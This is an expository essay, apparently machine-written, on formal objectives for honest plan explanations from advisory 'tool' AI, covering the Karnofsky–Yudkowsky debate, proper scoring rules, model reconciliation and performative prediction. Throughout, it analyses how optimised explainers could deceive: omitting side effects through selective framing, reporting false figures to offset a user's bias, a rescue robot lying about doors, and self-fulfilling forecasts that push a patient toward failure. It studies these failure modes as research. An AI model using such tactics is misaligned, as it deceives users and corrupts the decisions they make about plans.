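# Formal objectives for honest explanation of plans, and the human-simulator failure

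## The planning AI that only advises, and the step where it explains itself

A planning oracle, or tool AI, is an artificial intelligence that only outputs plans and explanations for people to act on. A user asks how to reach a goal, the system produces a plan and explains it, and the user decides whether to carry it out. An agent, by contrast, carries out its plans itself. The planning oracle is attractive because its plans are carried out only if a person chooses to do so. But that choice depends on what the user understands, and when a plan is too complicated to check by hand, most of that understanding comes from the explanation. The same plan can be explained in many ways, so the design has to determine which explanation the user reads. Often it does this through an objective, the quantity that training or search maximizes. The question here is which objective to choose, and how a bad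 choice affects the user.

### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a planning AI that only advises in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It expected an AGI to reshape the world to maximise a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, and concluded that someone had to find a function in harmony with human wants before anyone switched the machine on. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe from switching on such an AGI above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety argument. He thought the Institute had overlooked the safer option of building the machine without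 the part that acts.

Karnofsky's model for an AI that only advises was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one in a form the driver can read. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first instruction, which is to calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent's second instruction is to execute that action. The tool's is to summarise the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. Since neither of the tool's instructions tells it to maximise anything about the reader, he saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive. The tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option top, but that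 would be an ordinary error that the user could find by experiment.

Karnofsky had written the idea out as a program a year earlier, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Institute. Tallinn objected that a system may have implicit goals even when nobody designed it to maximise a parameter, and gave the example of an oracle that maximises the probability that its answer is true (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky replied the next day with this pseudocode:

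1. `construct_utility_function` takes the user's request and turns it into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky asks only for a human level of skill at understanding what the speaker wants.
2. `prediction_function` goes through a fixed list of possible actions and forecasts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data.
3. The scoring rule grades every forecast, and the program keeps the action with the highest grade, `$leading_action`.
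4. `report($leading_action)` hands that action to an interface like the one in Google Maps, which splits the plan into parts and shows forecasts for different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the same one. Neither commented on the report step that ends the program, which had been a bare `print` command in a cruder sketch five days earlier. Unlike `print`, which copies a value to the screen, the report step has to work out what to show.

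### Four missing parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) answered for the Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He said Karnofsky had named four components of the program without explaining how they would work: one that understands what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner, and a function that explains the plan to the user.

No program can consider every possible action, and even route-finding software relies on shortcuts that may return a good route when a better one exists. Yudkowsky argued that the answer to a hard problem depends both on the utility function and on which plans the search procedure can easily generate. So "because it scored highest" is rarely a complete explanation of why the system proposes a plan, since the proposal also depends on the search having found that plan and missed others.

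He gave two examples of the report step. In the first, the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, and the player asks why. The actual reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, with a formula scoring the position at the end of each branch. The program could display the whole tree, but no player could read it. In the second, a planning oracle outputs a DNA sequence and a claim that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The user cannot confirm even the intermediate claim that the chain of amino acids will fold into the shape the system describes. A laboratory could make the protein and check, so the example matters most for plans that people cannot try on a small scale and can fully test only by carrying them out.

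A system that displays a plan's consequences instead of the calculation behind it needs a rule for choosing which consequences to include. In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that every action has so many consequences that a complete list would never end. Any explanation short enough to read must therefore leave some out. He imagined a plan that frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A system with no information about the value of music would have no reason to mention this effect.

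Yudkowsky suggested that the rule "Describe the consequences of an action to the user", put more formally, becomes something like "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality". To pursue that objective, the system has to model the user as well as the world, predict what the user will believe after each possible explanation, and pick the explanation with the best predicted match. Such a planning oracle still takes no action except to speak, but it chooses its words for their effect on the user's mind, much as an agent plans its actions. He argued that the obvious substitutes go wrong too. If the system maximises how good the final outcome is, a false statement that leads the user to a good result scores well. Maximising accuracy can also go wrong, and he borrowed a reader's example of a patient whose reaction to a grim prognosis makes it come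 true.

### The case for a fixed display

Karnofsky did not accept that Yudkowsky's translation was the only way to fill in the report step. He answered in the comments with a version built on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which predicts its future inputs by weighing all the computer programs that could have produced its past ones. He chose AIXI because it is precise and did not claim it was a promising route. His program would compute the best policy and then print it with a fixed algorithm "not driven by a utility function". Another fixed algorithm would answer questions about the policy's effects. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

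Yudkowsky replied that AIXI has nothing readable to print, because the programs inside it could represent the world in any terms and its plans are bare output signals. Another commenter thought this too pessimistic, since people could inspect the programs or look at samples of the futures they predict. If AIXI were fed all of Wikipedia, for example, it could show likely future versions of Wikipedia. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' internal calculations either, but the route map lets him follow what the program predicts and roughly why. He said software developers had repeatedly met this difficulty and built interfaces that overcame it. Yudkowsky offered the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, as a program whose reasons would be much harder to extract because it blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its makers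 had good interfaces for that purpose, but neither he nor Yudkowsky gave evidence on this.

Other readers took the case for plain display further. One observed that engineers already have a format for most plans, such as a map for a route, a blueprint for a transistor or a diagram for a piece of software. None of these requires a model of the mind of the person reading it. This commenter thought that manipulators model their listeners in detail, while honest people more or less share their thoughts. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reprint of that part of the post, described the tool as a decision procedure with no utility function of its own, which takes in scores, returns the number of the best option and stops.

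A tool for one narrow domain seems to need no objective over beliefs. A route map leaves out nearly everything about the journey, but human designers decided what to omit before any driver asked a question, and the program does not search for a picture that will have some effect on this driver. Another commenter said, roughly, that people did the hard work of deciding that a line on a map is a useful way to show a route, whereas a planner for arbitrary problems needs some way to make that kind of decision itself. Yudkowsky conceded that a superhuman planning oracle might have human-readable thoughts, or thoughts that a translator could render without reasoning about what humans understand, which he called hard but did not rule out. Nobody in the exchange described such a translator. Developers who train a model to write explanations in ordinary language do not have a fixed printer in Karnofsky's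 sense, because the training rewarded some explanations over others, and that reward is an objective even if nobody wrote a utility function into the program.

### What makes an explanation honest

From here on, an honest explanation is one that states what the system takes to be true and does not create a false impression by what it selects or omits. For a planning oracle, what the system takes to be true is the content of its predictor, the part that forecasts what people will observe if they carry out the plan.

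An honest explanation reports what the system has computed, which may differ from what is true. Suppose a town council asks how to stop its river flooding, and the system proposes a levee. It predicts a 90% chance that the town stays dry and a 30% chance that the levee pushes water onto farmland downstream. An explanation that gives both figures, with enough context for the council to weigh them, is honest. If a better model of the river would put the risk to the farmland at 60%, the explanation leaves the council with a false belief, but it is still honest because the system relied on the same forecast. If the system computes 30% but reports 60%, it has misreported its forecast, even if 60% turns out to be the better number.

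Suppose the explanation says that the levee will very probably keep the town dry and costs less than the alternatives, both of which are true, but leaves out the farmland. This is selective framing, which means choosing among true statements so that the user forms a misleading overall picture. Someone checking each sentence would find no error. Persuasion, by contrast, depends on how the system chose the explanation. The system is persuading if it chose the explanation for its effect on the user's belief or choice, whether or not the explanation informs. For example, a system that opens with a photograph of the last flood because the picture makes a yes vote more likely is persuading, even if the photograph also teaches the council something. By this definition, even Yudkowsky's accuracy objective is a kind of persuasion, aimed at true beliefs, which is perhaps why he found it alarming.

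The definition is vague about which omissions are dishonest, and I doubt that anyone can remove the vagueness entirely. Every explanation omits nearly everything, so omission alone cannot count as dishonest. The test is whether the missing fact would have changed the user's picture of something they care about. To apply it, a system needs some idea of what the user cares about, which is the music problem again.

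Developers do publish standards of conduct for AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it has a crucial role in their training. Anthropic says the ethics section covers the "high standards of honesty" it wants from Claude. But training also needs a way to grade particular explanations against such standards, and a grader who does not know about the farmland cannot mark an explanation down for leaving it out.

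### Notation

A few symbols make the proposals easier to compare.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | the world, including what happens after the user chooses | whether the town and the farmland flood |
| *π* | the plan | build the levee |
| *e* | the explanation | the text the council reads |
| *b* | the user's belief after reading *e*, as probabilities over possible *w* | the council's estimate of the risk to the farmland |
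| *c* | the user's choice | the vote |
| *q* | the system's own forecast of *w* if the user carries out *π* | 90% and 30% |

The explanation *e* shapes the belief *b*, the belief shapes the choice *c*, and the choice shapes part of the world *w*. Karnofsky's fixed display uses a rule *R*, written in advance, to produce *e* = *R*(*π*, *q*). Yudkowsky's translation instead requires a measure *M*(*b*, *w*) of how well the belief matches the world, and selects the *e* that maximizes the system's expected value of *M*. An honest *e* reports *q* faithfully, and what it includes or omits does not lead *b* away from *q* on matters relevant to the choice.

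The proposals below differ mainly in which of these quantities they reward. Some reward the match between *b* and *w*, and must account for the fact that *e* can change *w* through *c*. Others reward *c*, either because the user approves of the plan or because the decision turns out well. More ambitious proposals try to make *e* report *q* directly. The main concern with these is the human simulator, a system that answers as a person would after seeing the same observations. Debate and similar schemes reward an *e* that survives an opponent's attempts to discredit it. Experiments on trained models provide evidence on several of these disputes, including whether an explanation that helps people predict a system also gives the system's real reasons.

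## Rewarding explanations that make the user's beliefs accurate

The most direct way to choose an explanation *e* is to reward the system for how accurate the user's belief *b* is after reading it, as graded by the score *M*(*b*, *w*). The system has to pick its words before anyone knows *w*, so it uses its own forecast *q* to work out which explanation will score best on average:

*J*(*e*) = Σ *q*(*w*) · *M*(*b*, *w*), summed over every possible *w*

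Yudkowsky stated the objective of rewarding explanations that make the user's beliefs accurate in order to warn against it. He never made the case for it, although there is a good one.

### Why an accuracy score favours disclosure

The choice of *M* matters a lot. Suppose the system's reward were the probability the user had given to the outcome that occurs. In the flood example, the system put the risk to the farmland at 30%. If its explanation leaves the town council at 30%, its average reward is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. If it convinces the council that the risk is zero, its average reward rises to 0.7. This choice of *M* would therefore reward the system for making the user certain of whichever outcome it considers most likely.

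A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. Under such a rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by stating the true probability. A common one is the logarithmic score, *M*(*b*, *w*) = log₂ *b*(*w*), the logarithm, in bits, of the probability the user gave to what happened. A user who was certain of the right answer scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −1, one who gave it 25% scores −2, and one who ruled it out scores minus infinity.

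With this score, the system's expected reward splits into two sums:

Σ *q*(*w*) log₂ *b*(*w*) = Σ *q*(*w*) log₂ *q*(*w*) − Σ *q*(*w*) log₂ [*q*(*w*) / *b*(*w*)]

The first sum on the right depends only on what the system knows, so no choice of words can change it. The sum after the minus sign is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, and the average of *b*(*w*)/*q*(*w*) under *q* is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when *b* equals *q*, so the best possible explanation gives the user exactly the system's own forecast.

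This argument assumes a rational user, meaning one who understands the explanation, believes it is accurate and has no evidence that the system doesn't also have. If the system tells this user *q*, then *b* becomes *q*, and no other explanation can score better. The arithmetic for the council and its farmland is as follows.

| What the explanation does | What the council then believes | Expected score |
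|---|---|---|
| leaves the farmland out | 10%, its estimate beforehand | −1.10 bits |
| reports the forecast of 30% | 30% | −0.88 bits |
| exaggerates the risk | 60% | −1.15 bits |

Leaving out the farmland lowers the system's score by 0.22 bits even though every remaining sentence is true, so in this case the objective penalises selective framing as well as false statements. The system also gets the same score whether an accurate picture leads the council to build the levee or reject it, whereas a system rewarded for approval gets more reward if the council approves it. A councillor who worries about farmers can use the same forecast as one who worries about the budget, so councillors don't need to agree on what the town should want before the system explains the plan.

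The proof requires that *w* not depend on what the user reads, because an explanation that can change the outcome gives the system a second way to raise its score.

### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this objective into a method for training a language model. They were concerned that models state falsehoods with complete confidence, which leads readers to make bad decisions confidently. They wanted the model's text to help readers make calibrated forecasts, so that about 40% of the answers to which a reader assigns a 40% probability are correct.

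Each training round uses a question and answer from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions. Another language model turns the question into an open-ended request for a paragraph on the topic, and the model in training writes the paragraph. A reader then sees the paragraph and the original question and assigns probabilities to possible answers. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained small models to imitate a larger model acting as the reader. They explicitly assumed that the answer to a question does not depend on the text the model writes, which holds for trivia.

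They applied the method to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and compared the result with a copy they trained on the same data to give correct answers. Readers of the model trained on readers' forecasts were much better calibrated, and their answers were at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers on TriviaQA, and for simulated readers it carried over to science exams, biomedical questions and short biographies. When asked about Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, the model trained for correctness listed dates and teams without hedging. The model trained on readers' forecasts gave one claim about his employers a 75% probability and another 50%, and wrote that it was uncertain where he was born.

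So the objective works as a training signal, at least for trivia. The readers in the experiment were close to the rational user in the proof, because they were told to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. Band and colleagues defined calibration relative to a particular reader, so a model that is calibrated for one reader may be miscalibrated for another.

### The informative speaker

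Cognitive scientists use almost the same formula to describe ordinary conversation. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review a family of models known as Rational Speech Act (RSA) models. A speaker knows the state of the world *w* and chooses an utterance *u* with this utility:

*U*(*u*; *w*) = log *P*_Lit(*w* | *u*)

*P*_Lit is the belief of a "literal listener", who assumes that the utterance is true and rules out every state in which it would be false. The utility is the logarithmic score of that listener's belief. When the speaker is unsure about the world, Goodman and Frank replace the utility with its expected value given what the speaker knows, which makes it the same as *J*(*e*). The version in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) subtracts a penalty for each utterance, so extra words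 raise the utility only if they add enough information to offset their penalty.

Goodman and Frank illustrate the model with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only, and one with neither. One is the speaker's friend, and the speaker can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". If the friend has both, "glasses" leaves the literal listener split evenly between two faces, for a score of −1 bit, while "hat" identifies the face and scores 0, so the speaker will tend to say "hat". A listener who knows this and hears "glasses" guesses that the friend has no hat, because the speaker would probably have mentioned one. If the speaker picks utterances in proportion to the probability the literal listener would then give the right face, the listener should be 75% sure of that guess.

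People do seem to listen this way. In one experiment Goodman and Frank describe, participants divided $100 between possible interpretations, and their average bets closely matched the model's predictions. These models mainly describe what listeners assume, and Goodman and Frank leave open how rational real speakers are. The models also don't have to assume that the speaker wants to inform. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) calls the usual speaker "epistemically" informative and notes that a different utility function would lead the listener to different conclusions.

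These models enforce honesty by assuming a literal listener, who believes every utterance. A false utterance makes this listener assign zero probability to the true state, so the utterance scores minus infinity. The models lose this protection against false utterances if the listener discounts what the speaker says.

### Correcting the user's model of a plan

In automated planning, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a user may find a good plan baffling because the user and the planner have different models of the task. A model consists of a goal, a list of facts about the starting situation, and a set of actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The user's model may contain errors. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model, each of which changes one item to match the planner's.

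Let *H* be the user's model after the corrections. The explanation is complete if the proposed plan *π* is now the cheapest one that reaches the goal:

cost of *π* in *H* = lowest cost of any plan in *H*

A minimally complete explanation is the complete explanation with the fewest corrections. The definition assumes that the user can plan as well as the machine and so, given those corrections, can work out that no better plan exists.

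The paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it can move safely. Its plan for delivering a block is to pick it up, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. A user who thinks the robot can move without preparation sees the tucking as a wasted step. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify that step. But if they later learn that the robot must also crouch before moving, the plan will look wrong again, because the explanation left out that tucking the arm also lowers the body.

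A stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, prevents this. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) requires that, after such an explanation, no additional information about the robot's model would make the plan invalid or less than optimal. In the Fetch example, the explanation must include two corrections: tucking lowers the robot's body, and moving requires a lowered body.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method by deleting parts of the user's model at random and measuring how long the explanations were. In a block-stacking task with ten differences between the user's model and the planner's, minimally complete explanations needed two or three corrections and monotonic ones three to five. On the hardest stacking problems, the search for a minimally complete explanation took nearly two hours with ten differences, compared with 18 seconds with three. No people read the explanations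 in these tests, and the researchers assumed that the planner already knew the user's model exactly.

Reconciliation in effect scores only the user's belief about whether a better plan exists. If that belief is correct, the rest of the user's model can stay wrong. The researchers consider this an advantage, pointing out that doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's.

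### Ten routine answers and one side effect

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky said that if anyone showed him a specification of a planning oracle, he would ask for clarification until it was precise enough, and then show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. The logarithmic score is precise enough for this test.

The proof that full disclosure is best assumed that the explanation could be long enough to include everything. Suppose the council will read only one paragraph, and the system has two candidates of equal length. The first settles ten routine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the work will close the bridge road and whether the levee will have a footpath. The questions are independent, and the council had put each at 50%, so settling each one raises the score from −1 to 0, for a total gain of 10 bits. The second discloses that the levee will flood the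 farmland. In this version of the example, the system is certain of the flooding, and the council thought it 10% likely. The gain is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, so the first paragraph scores higher.

The system writes about the footpath. All its statements are true, and by the score, the council is much better informed than it would have been after reading the other paragraph. The council then votes for the levee without knowing what will happen to the farms. The objective penalised selective framing when the explanation had no length limit, but now rewards it.

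A sophisticated reader might notice what the paragraph leaves out, as the listener did with the hat. This could make things worse, because if the council expects the system to mention any serious harm, it will take silence as reassurance and lower its estimate below 10%. The system can predict this and will count it against saying nothing. But the estimate would have to drop below 1 in 1,024, about 0.1%, before mentioning the farmland was worth more than ten routine answers.

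A system rewarded for making the user's beliefs accurate earns little for disclosing a small risk. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) discusses Chester v Afshar, a 2004 case in which the court found against a surgeon who had not told a patient about a 1–2% chance of paralysis. Suppose a patient assumes the chance is 0.1% and the system knows it is 2%. Telling the patient raises the expected score by about 0.06 bits, while settling a single routine question raises it by about seventeen times as much. The court judged the omission by how much paralysis matters to a patient, which the score does not measure.

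The obvious fix is to weight each question's score by the question's importance before adding the scores up. As long as the weights are fixed in advance, the system still does best when the user's belief about each question matches its forecast. The weights only change which questions get space in the explanation. In the levee example, the explanation would cover the farmland if that question were weighted slightly more than three times as heavily as a routine one, which seems uncontroversial.

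The difficulty is finding someone who can supply the weights. The council can weight only the questions it has thought of, and if it had thought carefully about the farmland, it could have asked about it. Developers could give extra weight to broad categories such as deaths, injuries and damage to other people's property. This is probably worth doing and would cover the farmland and the paralysis, but it would miss harms that no one had thought to put in a category.

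A more ambitious approach is for the system to derive the weights from what the user wants. Karnofsky's program already contains a function that turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes, so each question could be weighted by how much its answer affects that score. But if the function leaves out the farmland, the planner would pick a levee without considering the farms, and the explanation would give questions about the farms no weight. The explanation would therefore fail when the user most needs it to reveal a flaw in the plan.

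Existing methods mostly leave open how to choose the weights. Chakraborti and colleagues treat all corrections as equally important, but say that a designer could assign them different costs without changing the algorithm. Band and colleagues would have preferred to train on users' losses from real decisions, which would have supplied the weights automatically. Those losses are hard to obtain, so the weights depended on which questions were in TriviaQA.

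### A user who halves every risk

The scoring rule is proper with respect to the user's belief *b*, but the system controls only the explanation *e*. This made no difference for the rational user. Suppose instead that the user has learned to distrust alarming forecasts and halves every risk the system reports. The true forecast is 20%. If the system reports 20%, the user believes 10%, and the expected score is −0.79 bits. If the system reports 40%, the user believes 20%, and the expected score rises to −0.72 bits, the highest possible. A system that can predict the user's habit will therefore report a false number, which gives the user an accurate belief.

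The gain is small, but a system that maximises the score will take it. The gain also depends on the user's habit staying the same. If the user finds out that the system doubles its figures and starts dividing by four, the system has to report 80% to convey a risk of 20%. If the user halves every figure, the system cannot convey a true risk above 50%. If half the council halves the stated risk and half takes it literally, the best single figure for a true risk of 20% is about 26%, which leaves some members believing 26%, others 13%, and none the true figure.

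Something like this has happened with real people. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed or whether an online comment was sarcastic. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, then saw a second mark showing the advice and could move their own. The researchers told them the advice was right about 80% of the time. Its stated confidence was roughly accurate, but people changed their answer only about half the time.

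The researchers trained a model to predict when people would respond to the advice and by how much. They kept the recommended answer the same and used the model to search for a way of changing the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers as accurate as possible. Overstating the confidence improved the final answers, both in simulations and in new experiments with hundreds of participants. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and the objective was accuracy rather than a logarithmic score. But the mechanism is the same as in the halving example, because the system models the user and optimises their final belief by displaying a false number. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

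*When Can My AI Lie?* (2023) defends concealed adjustments as necessary when the user is biased and the decision affects someone else, and gives an example from healthcare. The argument has some merit. If the councillors habitually dismiss risks to farmers, giving them the true figure of 20% respects their right to an honest report but leaves the farmers less protected. But the adjustment helps only if the system has judged the bias correctly, and a user who does not know about the adjustment cannot point out that the system has misjudged them.

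### Explanations that are shorter because they are false

Model reconciliation has a similar problem. Its objective is to find the fewest corrections that make the plan look optimal. The 2017 paper adds a rule that every correction must agree with the planner's own model. Without this rule, according to the paper, the planner could give explanations it knows to be untrue. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its owner eat healthily.

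In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a robot searching a damaged building while its human supervisor has only the original floor plan. Asked for a photograph of the swimming pool, the robot proposes a roundabout route, and the supervisor wants to know why it isn't taking the direct one. Rubble blocks the way in several places, and the shortest honest explanation has to mention two of them. But the robot could falsely say that the floor plan is wrong and that there is no door between the robot and the pool. The lie makes the roundabout route look just as good with one correction instead of two, so it is the better explanation when the measure is fewest corrections.

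The robot could also say that rubble blocks the door when the door is clear. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a lie of commission, because the robot invents something. They call the missing door a lie of omission, because the robot denies something in its own model. Their use of "omission" is unusual, because both lies are false statements. They also describe a more extreme version, called a persuasion process, in which the plan does not have to be the best one even in the robot's own model. The robot then looks for any set of beliefs that would make the user accept the plan.

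They stress that no robot will tell these lies by accident. Under the 2017 rule, the search moves only towards the planner's true model, so a programmer would have to remove the rule on purpose. Searching without it is also usually harder, since there are many more false models than true corrections. They make one exception, for information that a minimal explanation leaves out. In the building, a wall near the pool has collapsed and opened another route, but the honest two-item explanation does not mention it. When the supervisor learns about the wall, the plan once again makes no sense to them. A monotonic explanation would have avoided this, and here it also needs only two corrections.

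People do not all object to such lies, which might make removing the rule tempting. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked three groups of about 50 people to imagine themselves in a search team that can send only short messages. Each group judged a false explanation that was easier to send than the true one. When the listener was a robot, about 60% thought the lie was fine. Participants also leaned towards accepting it when the listener was human, but not once they heard that the teammate would find out. Many people were even more comfortable with an explanation that was accurate but had played no part in the planning, and only 15% opposed this between two humans. That kind of explanation can leave the user with true beliefs about the building but a false belief about how the system made its decision.

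### Requiring truth, and hiding the questions

One reply is to have the system maximise *J*(*e*) only over explanations in which every sentence agrees with what the system believes. This applies the 2017 rule to explanations in general, and it rules out both the doubled risk and the missing door.

Under this rule, the user who halves every risk will now hear 20% and believe 10%. But the system can still say other true things. It can tell the user that readers of its past reports acted as if the risks were half of what it stated, and if this changes the user's habit, the score goes up. It can also show a photograph of the last flood next to the figure, because that raises the user's estimate by about the right amount. Both are persuasion, in that the system chooses what to present for its effect. The truth rule and the score treat them the same, even though the first gives the user a reason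 to correct a mistake and the second offsets that mistake with another one.

The paragraph about the footpath also passes, since all of it is true. A stronger rule, based on the idea of a monotonic explanation, would require that no other fact the system knows would change the user's mind about the plan. This is close to the test for a dishonest omission and has the same weakness. If the system's model of the user's goals leaves out the farmland, the explanation will leave it out too.

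Enforcing truth is also much easier in a planning program than in a trained model. The program's model of the world is a file, and anyone can check a correction against it. A large trained model has no such file, so someone first has to find out what it represents as true.

The other reply is to score the user on questions that the system cannot foresee, so that it cannot concentrate on a few convenient ones. The system writes its explanation, someone then asks the user a question, and the system receives the score of the user's answer. Band and colleagues do something close to this. Their model writes its paragraph from a broad request, without seeing the exact question or the answer.

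This stops the system from choosing the questions, but somebody still has to choose them, and the probability of asking each question now acts as its weight. Suppose the examiner picks one at random from eleven questions, the council's ten routine ones and the one about the farmland. The paragraph on routine matters raises the expected score by 10/11, or 0.91 bits, and the paragraph on the farmland raises it by 3.3/11, or 0.30 bits, so the system writes about the footpath again. For the system to write about the farmland instead, the examiner would have to ask about it more than three times as often as about any one of the routine matters, which is the same ratio as before.

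Scoring only the user's worst answer would reverse the choice. After the routine paragraph, the worst answer is the one about the farmland, with a loss of 3.3 bits. After the farmland paragraph, it is the answer to a routine question left at 50%, with a loss of 1 bit. So the system would disclose the side effect. But this rule prioritises the question on which the user is most mistaken, even if it is trivial. If the council thought it only 5% likely that the levee would be grey, and it will be grey, the loss on that answer is 4.3 bits, and the system would use the paragraph to explain the colour instead of the effect on the farmland.

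Changing who asks the questions would probably help more. If the farmers downstream ask some of them, they will ask about their fields, and a system that predicts this has a reason to mention the fields. Planning researchers have also built systems that let the user ask questions. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a user's question about an alternative becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem. A councillor who wanted to know why the system had not proposed a pumping station could have it plan again with the station included, and compare the two plans. Neither approach requires anyone to put a number on importance, but both require someone to suspect what matters. The farmers can ask about their fields only if they know that a levee upstream might affect them.

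## When the explanation changes what happens, and ways to remove that incentive

An accuracy score rewards full disclosure only if the outcome stays the same whatever the user reads. Explanations of plans rarely meet that condition, because people read them to decide what to do. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* illustrates the problem with an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a planning oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there isn't one, that the patient will die soon whatever they do, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, as the system predicted, so the report was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

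This answer scores well on both the plan and the explanation. A planner that counts only the disease and the cost treats it as a free cure. A designer could fix that by adding the patient's survival to the goal, but this would not change the explanation's score. The patient gave death a probability of 99.999% and then died, so the logarithmic score is within 0.00002 bits of perfect.

### Two accurate reports

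The same thing can happen in less dramatic cases. Suppose a patient wants to know whether a demanding course of treatment will work. If the system forecasts a 50% chance, the patient keeps going and the chance is 50%. If it forecasts 1%, the patient gives up and the chance drops to 1%. The table also shows the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

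| The system says | Chance after the patient reads it | Expected squared error | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −1 bit |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0099 | −0.08 bits |

Both reports are self-fulfilling explanations, which become accurate because the user acts on them. The second scores far better on either measure, so a system that maximises accuracy will tell the patient to expect failure. Requiring every sentence to agree with the system's forecast doesn't prevent this, since that forecast is 1% once the patient has read the report.

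The formula for the logarithmic score shows where the incentive comes from. Let *q*ₑ be the system's forecast given that the user reads *e*:

*J*(*e*) = Σ *q*ₑ(*w*) log₂ *q*ₑ(*w*) − Σ *q*ₑ(*w*) log₂ [*q*ₑ(*w*) / *b*(*w*)]

The first sum, a constant in a fixed world, now depends on *e* and rises as the outcome becomes more predictable. The system can therefore improve its score by making the world easier to forecast. Sometimes this would help the patient. If an encouraging report raised the chance of success to 95%, its expected squared error would be 0.0475, lower than that of the 50% report. The 1% report would still score better, because failure after it is more certain than success after the encouraging report.

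### Proper scoring rules without a fixed world

McCarthy explicitly stated the assumption of a fixed world in an early paper on scoring rules (1956), and most later work makes it too, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens when that assumption fails.

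Let *f*(*p*) be the probability the forecaster would give the event after reporting *p*. Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes it a fixed point of *f*. If *f* is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, so the forecaster can always be honest. But some other report usually scores higher. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule (one with no ties for the best report), there are cases where the only honest report scores lower than a dishonest one. If the scoring rule and *f* are both smooth, and *f* is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 the best report is not a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

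Even a small influence on the outcome can reward a dishonest report. Suppose people try a little harder when they expect to succeed, so that each extra percentage point in the report adds 0.2 points to the real chance of success. Suppose also that 30% is the only honest report. Its expected squared error is 0.21. If the system reports 23.3% instead, the real chance falls to 28.7% and the expected squared error falls to 0.207. This report is wrong by 5.3 points, but it makes failure slightly more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

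Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how wrong the best report can be. If *f* and the scoring rule are smooth enough, then

distance between *p* and *f*(*p*) ≤ *L* × *g* / *γ*

where *L* is the most that the report can move the real probabilities per unit of change. The other two terms come from the score that an honest forecaster expects. Its slope *g* measures the gain from making the outcome more predictable, and its curvature *γ* measures how heavily the rule punishes a misreport. For squared error and two outcomes, the bound works out as *L* times the distance between the report and 50%. The report of 23.3% is as wrong as this allows.

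With only two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how much a prediction can influence the outcome can choose a scoring rule that makes the prediction's error as small as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. They give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A model trained on such a rule might forecast poorly when the probability is close to 1/2.

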